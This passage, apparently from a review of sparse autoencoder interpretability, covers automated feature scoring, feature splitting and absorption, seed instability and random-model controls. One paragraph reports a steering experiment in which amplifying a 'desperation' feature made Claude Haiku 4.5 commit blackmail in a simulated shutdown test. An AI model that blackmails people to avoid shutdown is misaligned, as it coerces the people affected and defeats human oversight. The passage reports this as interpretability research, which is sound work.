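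Nobody can rate millions of features by hand, so researchers use automated interpretation, in which one language model describes a feature and a second uses the description to predict the feature's activity in new passages. In the original method, simulation, the second model predicts how strongly the feature is active on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced tests that require less computation in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection, the model predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 passages. These ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60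 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so the automated scores are only a rough substitute for human judgment.

Under all these methods, a clear feature can score badly because its description is poor. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this with an intruder test. A person sees five passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from a model with 135 million parameters. They were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven.

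The intruder test also gives some direct evidence about alien concepts. If a feature followed a pattern that machines could detect and people could not, a language model should beat people at finding the intruder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the researchers found largely the same features easy or hard, with a correlation of 0.85, but Claude mostly scored lower. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the language models weren't finding convoluted patterns that people miss. This evidence is limited because the model under study was tiny and Claude learned from human text. A pattern that neither Claude nor the researchers could recognize would look like noise to both, and some of the one in seven features with near-chance scores could follow such patterns.

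In the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict their activations from the descriptions. The features were significantly easier to predict on average. For four features with straightforward meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, they also had Opus grade how well about 1,000 activating passages per feature matched its description. Opus judged the passages with strong activations highly consistent with the descriptions. Because the grading covered only text that activated a feature, it could not show how much text fitted the description without activating the feature. Templeton and colleagues said this was harder to measure. As a basic check, they ran the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge through the model in several languages, and the bridge feature was strongly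 active each time.

### Rare features and false alarms

A description that predicts activity can go wrong in two ways. Its sensitivity is the share of active tokens that it picks out, and its specificity is the share of inactive tokens that it correctly leaves out. (Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" for how often a concept is present when its feature is active, which corresponds to the description's sensitivity here.) If a feature is active on a share *p* of tokens, and its description has sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, then

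share of picks that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

Suppose a feature is active on 0.1 percent of tokens and its description has 85 percent sensitivity and 85 percent specificity. In a million tokens, the feature is active on 1,000, and the description matches 850 of them. It also matches 15 percent of the other 999,000, which is 149,850 false positives. The feature is therefore active on only 850 of the 150,700 tokens the description matches, or about 0.6 percent. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the same description would be right 85 percent of the time. For even half its matches in ordinary text to be correct, its specificity would have to be about 99.9 percent.

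*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested whether predictions based on feature descriptions could replace the features' true activity in one layer of Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at a time. They gave another language model the descriptions, had it predict each feature's activity, and ran Pythia on the predictions. Specificity was around 80 percent, which implies that about 6,500 inactive features were wrongly predicted to be active on each token. Even after they adjusted each feature's predictions to match how often and how strongly it was really active, Pythia did about as badly as when they replaced the layer's output with zeros. The predictor was a fairly weak model with 8 billion parameters, so a stronger one might make better predictions from the same descriptions. The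 test is also demanding, because errors on thousands of features add up.

Some descriptions are good enough to overcome the base-rate problem. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13 percent of the tokens in their data, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activity correlated at 0.74 with a simple measure of Arabic script, which rules out false alarms on the scale of the worked example. The description was still incomplete, because the feature was inactive on five instances of the Arabic prefix for "the" in their random examples, where another Arabic-script feature was active instead.

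But overly broad descriptions are common. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every "stop" gets a high simulation score, because few test passages contain the word in other phrases. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their features become narrower. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often it happens, by comparing descriptions with exact text patterns treated as the correct answer. About half the features had almost perfect descriptions, and the rest had descriptions that were too broad to varying degrees.

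One remedy is to test descriptions against harder inactive examples. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes testing whether a description can distinguish passages that activate a feature from passages that activate the most similar features. The test would also reveal when one description fits many features.

### How much a score depends on the test

The choice of test items can give away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Correct items averaged 1.9 highlighted tokens and decoys averaged 3.6. A rule that was given the decoys' highlight count and only counted highlights reached 96.9 percent accuracy on 500 GPT-2 features, compared with 83.8 percent for language models that had read the descriptions. Another rule, which used only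 the unlabelled highlights, scored 90.2 percent on 500 new features, compared with 84.4 percent for the language models.

Chen found no sign that the language models were using the counting trick, so their scores may still reflect real understanding of the descriptions, but the scores alone can't show this. Chen therefore tested 49 features on ordinary text without the cues. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among features. The descriptions do contain information about when features are active, but much less than an accuracy above 80 percent seems to imply.

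Scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text, the random sample of examples, the describing model and the wording of the descriptions. Together these choices affected scores more than the SAE's design did. Average detection scores for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text (chance is 0.5). But when the researchers drew new examples from the same text, the ten highest-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict.

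Sampling noise is a serious obstacle to finding alien concepts by looking through the features with the worst scores, since many of those features may have had an unlucky sample on a single run. *DECODE* (2026) adds that a low score can mean either a bad feature or a bad description of a good one.

Another problem is that averages treat all features alike. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that a dictionary can score well on randomly chosen features even if its most frequently active ones are hard to interpret, and they explore weighting scores by how often features are active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examines two dictionaries with this kind of gap. On a test that required ranking passages, the features that contributed most to the activations scored 9.5 and 11.8 percentage points lower than the others. A standard yes-or-no test on the same features showed almost no difference.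 Most features in a dictionary can therefore be interpretable even when the least interpretable ones account for a large part of the model's activity.

### Changing a feature

Researchers test whether a description predicts a feature's effects by setting the feature to a chosen value and running the rest of the model as usual. Setting it to zero is called ablation, and setting it to another value, often a very high one, is called steering or clamping. An SAE trains only on activations, not on what later parts of the model do with them, so if a description based on when a feature is active also predicts the feature's effects, that is new evidence that the description is right.

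Bricken and colleagues tested on a large scale whether a feature's description predicts its effect on the model's output. They gave Claude a description based only on the feature's activity and asked it to guess which tokens the feature made more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The researchers also ablated a feature for Arabic script, and the model became worse at predicting that script. When they held features at high values, the model generated text that matched the features' descriptions.

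Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by changing the values of its features. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When they set a feature for code errors to a high value on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they gave the same feature a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. Another feature was active on the names of functions that perform addition, including those that did so only by calling another function. When the researchers activated it on code that did something else, the model behaved as though it had to add.

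These results establish that a feature can cause the behaviour its description suggests, but the features were often set to values far outside their normal range. The results are weaker evidence that the model relies on these features in everyday use, and ablating them on ordinary text is a better test of that. Templeton and colleagues also chose which features to steer, so their successes don't show what share of the dictionary would respond as described.

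Some features are easier to understand from their effects than from their activity. Paulo and colleagues found one in Google's Gemma 2 9B model that makes words associated with reputation more likely. No simple description of the text that activates it worked well, and its detection score was only 0.6. The researchers then scored descriptions of features' effects. They generated text with and without a change to a feature, had a language model read the results, and measured how much the change raised the probability that model gave to the description. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high ones. Some features that seem incomprehensible from the passages that activate them may therefore have a simple description based on their effects.

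### A feature's role in the computation

Two features can be active on the same text and appear to promote the same words, yet do different things. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a pair that both seem to represent green. Both are active when someone asks Claude for the colour of grass, but suppressing one changes the answer to "red" and suppressing the other has no effect. The researchers traced which later features each one influences and found that the second feeds into features concerned with numerical colour codes. When they suppressed it and asked for the code for green, Claude gave the code for blue.

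Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. A perfect ranking would score 0, and random ordering would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it was given only the passages that activated each feature most strongly, 0.446 when the tokens each feature directly promoted were added, and 0.355 when the later features each one influenced were added as well. The groups were deliberately difficult, but within them the standard descriptions were almost useless for predicting which feature mattered.

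One pair of features shared the label "desperation." Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to commit blackmail in a simulated test in which it is about to be shut down. Strengthening one of the features made it commit blackmail, while strengthening the other did not. Judging from their connections, Goel and colleagues think the ineffective feature concerns describing a willingness to act and the effective one concerns acting on it. The label alone does not distinguish them.

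Researchers can also study a feature's role from the model's weights, without passages or a language model to describe them. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply a feature's directions by these weights to estimate which input tokens tend to activate the feature, which output tokens it promotes, and how it affects attention in the next layer. They count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over layers, about 24 percent of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B pass all three tests for output tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rises from almost zero in the first layers to more than half in the last.

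These percentages depend heavily on where Liu and Deng set their thresholds. They placed each one at the median of a chosen layer, so half the features in that layer fail each test automatically. The classification itself seems sound. Another language model that wasn't shown the labels gave largely the same classifications, and ablation confirmed that the features influence the tokens they appear to promote. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing a semantic feature changed the model's score for the relevant token more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did.

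A feature that fails the tests may still have a precise function. It might change which other positions a given position attends to, or make later positions more likely to attend to its own. Such a feature can't naturally be described as "text about X", although a person could still understand what it does. Passing the tests is also only limited evidence of understanding, because a list of similar tokens explains little about why the model promotes them at that moment. Probably far fewer than 25% of features have a fully understood role, but no study described here measures this.

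Unfamiliar procedures would also appear in features' roles. The features in the cake example would probably pass both weaker tests, since their labels were accurate and they would respond to steering as expected.

### Random transformers

If clear features are a sign that a model has learned human concepts, a model that has learned nothing should not have them. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer transformer and training an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, such as "file" or "nature". The rest responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as code, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them.

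The contrast between trained and random models is much weaker in larger models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE and used fuzzing to score the descriptions. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

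That control suggests that clear features can come from the input text. A model with random weights still gives every occurrence of "file" the same embedding, and the residual stream carries it to later layers, so an SAE can find a direction for "file" even in a model that cannot predict text. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to find, and that random networks preserve or even strengthen it.

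Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the features there were more abstract. Features in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Automated scores don't capture this difference because a feature for the word *file* is as easy to predict as one for a sophisticated concept, and often easier.

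These results undermine the inference from "most features have clear descriptions" to "the model computes with concepts people share". Some clear features may only pass along information about the input and not reflect what the model learned in training. The results don't suggest that the clear features are themselves alien, since a feature for the word "file" isn't. Features that cover many different tokens in later layers are better evidence of shared concepts. So are features whose effects match their descriptions, because a random model has no meaningful behaviour to affect.

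Another control uses a trained model but makes the dictionary partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave each feature a random direction and prevented training from moving it far. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, GPT-4o-mini predicted the activity of these features with 88 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for ordinary SAE features. The restricted dictionaries also scored 0.73 at causal editing, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. In this task, researchers try to make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about what language Parisians speak.

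The directions were only partly random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which let training determine up to 36 percent of its squared length. The encoder could also learn when each feature should be active. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The editing test also uses a learned selection of many features, so success doesn't show that any single feature has the right description. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs. Whether dictionary features match the model's own units is a separate question, and dictionaries trained on the same model can imply different units.

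### From clear features to human concepts

The choice of judge biases descriptions towards familiar concepts. The describing model learned from human text and is instructed to find a pattern it can put into words, so it will usually offer a familiar concept whether or not one fits. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example in which the standard description of a feature was "third-person singular verbs". Text written to match that description did not activate the feature, which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The true pattern here was easy to understand, but a describer could replace an unfamiliar pattern with a familiar one in the same way.

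A second language model acting as judge may share the associations of the model that wrote the description, as Gemini shared Gemma's odd response to "lack". Human results partly address this concern. People's ratings agree fairly well with the automated scores, and people usually beat language models on the intruder test, which needs no description. If shared machine associations explained most of the high scores, people should do worse than the models.

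A feature's description also depends on which passages it is based on. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on a feature's strongest activations were more specific but missed more of its weaker ones, while descriptions based on the full range could become too vague. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for weak activations, including uncertainty in the model, imperfect separation of features by the SAE, and a slightly wrong description. In the last case, the feature would have a shifted boundary, which the strongest activations are the least likely to reveal. A "dessert" feature with a shifted boundary would look ordinary if its twenty strongest passages were all about cake.

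Templeton and colleagues first noticed their code-error feature on a misspelled variable name in Python, then tested what else activated it. It was active on similar mistakes in other programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It was also active on division by zero and invalid function inputs, which aren't spelling mistakes. "Errors in code" fits all these cases, and programmers already have that concept. Checks like these depend on someone thinking of the right cases to compare.

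## Whether dictionary features are the model's own units

An accurate description of a feature doesn't show whether the language model uses that feature as a unit. Training forces an SAE to express every activation as a sum of a few directions, so it would produce a list of features even if the model had no such units. An odd category in the list might therefore come from the SAE rather than the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) sets out three conditions for a list of the model's own units. The list must be unique, with no equally good alternative, it must be complete, and its features must be atomic, meaning that none can be broken down into simpler ones.

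### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same one-layer transformer and compared their features for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to be active on every token of base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 had many more. This pattern, in which a larger dictionary has several narrower features in place of one, is called feature splitting.

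Of the three base64 features in the 4,096-feature dictionary, one was active mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third seemed to follow no rule. The researchers first noticed that the third feature responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They then decoded the passages that activated it most and found stretches of ordinary text, which the top passages for the other two features did not contain. The third feature responded to base64 strings that encode readable text. A programmer could easily state this rule, and the feature looked arbitrary only because people can't read base64 by eye.

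Other splits followed differences in which words the model predicts next. A small dictionary had a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. A larger dictionary had separate features for "the" in writing about machine learning, which promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and for "the" in abstract algebra, which promoted "subgroup". The abstract algebra feature doesn't match any existing word, but it is easy to describe.

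Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarise it more coarsely. If so, a larger dictionary would only add detail, and dictionary size would matter fairly little. But larger dictionaries can also damage the general features they keep.

### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this damage by prompting Google's Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word, a task in which the right answer is always known. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word, then searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the feature that best matched each probe. The features varied widely in accuracy, and no dictionary did as well as the probes.

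One dictionary had a feature that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. A feature for variants of "short" was active instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's did, but the feature was about five times as strong on this word, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Ablating the "short" feature affected the model's choice of letter far more than ablating any other feature. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction before ablating it. The model had therefore represented the first letter of "short", but the SAE included that information in the feature for the word instead of the main "starts with S" feature.

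A calculation shows why training rewards this. Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **t** the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose 5 of every 100 words starting with S are "short". The activation is **s** for the other 95 words and **s** + **t** for those 5.

A dictionary with the two natural features uses one feature at strength 1 for each of the 95 words and two for each of the 5, so the strengths add up to 95 + 10 = 105. Now suppose the encoder reads the first feature with **s** − **t** instead of **s**. The reading is still 1 for the 95 words, but for "short" it is 1 − 1 = 0. The encoder still reads the second feature with **t**, which gives it strength 1 on "short", and the feature's decoder direction becomes **s** + **t**. This dictionary also reconstructs every activation perfectly, but its strengths add up to 95 + 5 = 100. Its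 training loss is therefore lower, however small the weight on the L1 penalty.

Templeton and colleagues multiply each strength by the length of its direction, which reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. The direction **s** + **t** has length √2, so the total is 95 + 5√2, or about 102.1, still below 105. Top-k encoders have no penalty, but merging the two directions frees one of the *k* places for another feature.

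Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including top-k ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. They probably undercount it, because they include only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over.

The model's own category was the familiar "starts with S", and the SAE shifted its boundary to "starts with S, except for *short*". A shifted boundary like this could be mistaken for an alien concept.

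### Features made of other features

The pressure to use few features can also combine independent concepts. For example, a single feature for red circles may replace separate features for red and for circles. Leask and colleagues point out that this makes the larger dictionary sparser, because each coloured shape activates one feature instead of two, but leaves it without a feature for the colour alone.

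To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first one, which had 49,152 features and came from GPT-2 small. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test the parts, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of them and tried to pick the original feature from five options. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the features of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

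These results are evidence against the idea that dictionary features are atomic, but weaker evidence about how GPT-2 represents Einstein. The parts explain only 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions, and the rest may include something specific to each feature. Bricken and colleagues point out that features with similar effects on a model's predictions are likely to have similar directions. GPT-2 could therefore represent Einstein as a single unit whose direction overlaps with those of other scientists.

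Small dictionaries were also incomplete. Leask and colleagues compared feature directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing information, not just describing it more coarsely. The researchers used their judgement to set the minimum similarity for a close counterpart, choosing 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

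### Dictionaries that differ only in random seed

The most direct test of uniqueness is to train the same SAE twice with different seeds, the numbers that set its random starting weights. If the model's own units determined the features, changing the seed should make little difference to them.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained top-k SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 45 degrees.

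By this standard, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features, and two dictionaries of 32,768 features for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42 percent. When the researchers trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. The trend suggested that some features would remain unmatched however many dictionaries they trained. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a list of the features the model uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, want researchers to routinely report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

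But the share depends heavily on the SAE. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, agreement fell when the dictionary was larger or had more active features, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for top-k ones. Earlier studies that used L1 SAEs with smaller dictionaries had found that over 90 percent of features were shared between GPT-2 runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features return. They trained 96 top-k SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. The average was about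 three-quarters, but relatively few features were close to it: many reappeared in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group in almost none. This is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's, since the encoder directions don't have to match. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared SAE designs on the same layer:

| SAE design | Active features per token | FVE | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
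| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The most stable design reconstructs the activations least accurately, so stability alone is a poor reason to prefer a dictionary. Further training doesn't eliminate unstable features, since their share in the top-k SAEs levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features have less effect on the model than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features, taking out four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

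Each unstable feature rarely reappears, but as a group they occupy much the same relatively low-dimensional region of activation space with every seed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and confined another 20 to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 on nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. When many features lie in one plane, several sets of directions describe it about equally well.

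If this explains much of the instability in real models, the model's own structure in such a region may be the plane, and any one feature there is an arbitrary direction in that plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature. The SAE's design also has some influence on the features it finds. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) shows that if the encoder has to use the same directions as the decoder, with no offsets, training pushes features that are active together towards right angles. Designs with more freedom let such features overlap.

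### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that dictionaries can differ this much even if the model has a fixed set of units, which they call atoms. According to their recovery principle, a dictionary too small to hold every atom will recover the ones most common in its training text, and a larger one will recover those and more. Two dictionaries could then share common features but differ in rare ones.

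They prove this for an atom whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all atoms too rare to fit in the dictionary. The guarantee is fairly weak. If an atom's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power −1.5, for example, the guaranteed number of atoms grows with the cube root of dictionary size, so a dictionary eight times as large is guaranteed to contain only about twice as many. SAEs recovered far more atoms than this in simulations. The proof also assumes that the SAE allows the right number of active features, which nobody knows in advance for a real model.

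The principle leads to three predictions:

- Many features in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both.
- A large enough dictionary will contain both a general feature and its more specific versions.

Peng and colleagues tested these with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one called Nemotron. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers, which search engines can use to find similar texts. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 73 percent of the Gemini features and 69 percent of the Nemotron features had a match in all five larger dictionaries, again at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features. The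 baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. At most 15 percent of those directions were shared between collections, and usually about 1 percent.

For the third prediction, they used categories with known subcategories: word beginnings, places and biological species. The two largest dictionary sizes were best at recovering every level. In some cases, a general feature broke up as the dictionary grew, then returned at a larger size. The smallest Gemini dictionary had a feature for words starting with "a" that was active on 96 percent of the examples starting with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the best match was active on only 24 percent of them, because a separate "ab" feature had taken over. In the largest dictionary, the general feature was again active on 95 percent of them, alongside the specific features.

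Peng and colleagues explain this with the concepts "pet", "dog" and "cat". With room for only one feature, an SAE learns something close to "pet". With room for two, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no feature is active on all pets. With room for three, it can learn each concept separately. They call the mixtures "molecules". The number of active features also matters. When they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest ones, the "a" feature no longer broke up. But in both seed studies, allowing more active features made top-k dictionaries agree less.

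Peng's hopeful result for general features seems to contradict Chanin's proof that training rewards absorption, but the two rest on different assumptions. In Chanin's proof, "starts with S" has the same strength in every word, so merging it with "short" loses no information, and the penalty rewards the merger at any dictionary size. Peng and colleagues assume that the strengths of general and specific features vary separately, and that an SAE gains nothing by using fewer features than its limit. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary a little in a toy model, absorption became partial but did not disappear. It is still unclear which assumptions are closer to a real language model.

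The seed results are easier to reconcile with the theory. Although the share of matching features falls as dictionaries grow, the number can still rise. The 42 percent shared by the Pythia dictionaries is about 14,000 features, and the 30 percent shared by the much larger Llama dictionaries is about 39,000, though comparing different models is only a rough guide. The theory also predicts that common features should be more stable. As predicted, Gerasimov's stable features were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones. Paulo and Belrose's results are mixed, because the most frequently active features had matches in all eight other dictionaries, but many unmatched features were also active quite often.

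These tests are limited mainly by their use of embedding models, whose output summarises a finished text. A language model's residual stream also has to carry information that later layers need to predict the next token, so its features may behave differently. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next step. Agreement between the two embedding models was also modest. About 11,000 features (8 percent) in the largest Gemini dictionary had a Nemotron counterpart with an activity correlation of 0.7 or more. The matches included highly specific concepts, such as trade tariffs and species of milkvetch.

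### Matryoshka SAEs

Peng's results suggest repairing dictionaries by making them larger and less sparse. Another approach changes the training loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. The smallest might consist of the first 1,000 features, the next of the first 4,000, and so on. Each must reconstruct the activation without help from features outside it:

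loss = ‖**x** − **x′**₁‖² + ‖**x** − **x′**₂‖² + … + ‖**x** − **x′**ₙ‖²

Here **x′**₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest dictionary and **x′**ₙ the one from the full set.

Matryoshka SAEs remove much of the reward for absorption. Grindrod's example of a women's names feature that is inactive on "Lily" comes from a small model that Bussmann and colleagues trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had a general feature that was active on "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". A dictionary of 1,000 had a separate "Lily" feature, and the general one was inactive on that name. In a Matryoshka SAE, if the general feature belongs to the smallest dictionary and the "Lily" feature only to a larger one, this gap would worsen the smallest dictionary's reconstruction of "Lily".

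In an artificial test with known general and specific features, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features almost exactly. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and fewer overlapping directions, with slightly worse reconstructions. These results don't show which units are the model's own. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same features in every training run. Nesting also assumes that concepts run from general to specific, which suits names and punctuation but may not suit everything a model represents.

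### Are narrow or unstable features alien?

People can describe the specialised features for base64, "the" in abstract algebra and words starting with a lowercase "l". In the 131,072-feature Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues found chains of features such as food, potatoes and hash browns. Splitting would be a sign of alien concepts if the narrower features were harder to understand than the general ones they replace, but these don't seem to be. The examples were selected, so they show that splitting can produce clear features but not how often it does.

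Some features that appear with only one seed are also easy to describe. Paulo and Belrose found one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 on detection, where 0.5 is chance, but the feature it was paired with in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. On average, though, features found with more seeds scored higher. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable features had higher scores than unstable ones.

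The descriptions of unstable features don't suggest unusually sophisticated concepts. The word "substring" appears in 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent of the descriptions of stable features, while "phrase" appears in 4 percent of the unstable group and 32 percent of the stable group. Many unstable features seem to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. This evidence is limited, because the language model that wrote the descriptions might well describe the spelling when it fails to recognise a pattern. But removing unstable features does little harm to GPT-2's predictions, so any alien concepts among them would probably have little influence on its output.

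Stability is also a useful check on features with clear descriptions. Heap and colleagues showed that features from a transformer with random weights can score well on automated interpretation. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, many features still had high scores, but few were stable.

But a stable feature can have a boundary that the SAE created. The sparsity penalty favors the gap at "short" on every run, so the gap could appear with every seed. Comparing seeds would then not reveal it, but changing the dictionary size, the number of active features or the SAE design might.

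Chanin's ablation experiment offers a more direct test. Suppose the recipe model's "dessert" feature is inactive on cheese boards. Researchers could look for another feature that is active on them and contains part of the "dessert" direction. If ablating that feature stops the model from treating cheese boards as desserts when it plans a menu, but has no such effect once the "dessert" component is removed from the feature, then the model's concept is the ordinary one and the SAE created the gap. If researchers find no such feature, and the model also leaves cheese boards out when asked for a dessert menu, then the model's own concept of dessert probably excludes them.

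## Units that respond to several unrelated things

Unlike SAE features, neurons are part of the model itself, so they don't change with a dictionary's size, design or random seed. However, many neurons seem polysemantic. The neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text may mix several familiar concepts, or it may represent a single concept that covers them all and that people don't have. In late 2026, several studies argued that most neurons do have an understandable function, which would mean that fewer neurons could represent alien concepts of this kind.

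### What counts as polysemantic

Anyone who calls a neuron polysemantic has to decide how strong an activation counts as a response, how different two inputs must be to count as two things, and which human observer has to find them unrelated. A neuron that is strongly active on the Titanic and weakly active on steam engines responds to one thing at a high threshold and perhaps two at a low one. The feature for base64 strings that encode readable text looked arbitrary to people who hadn't decoded the strings.

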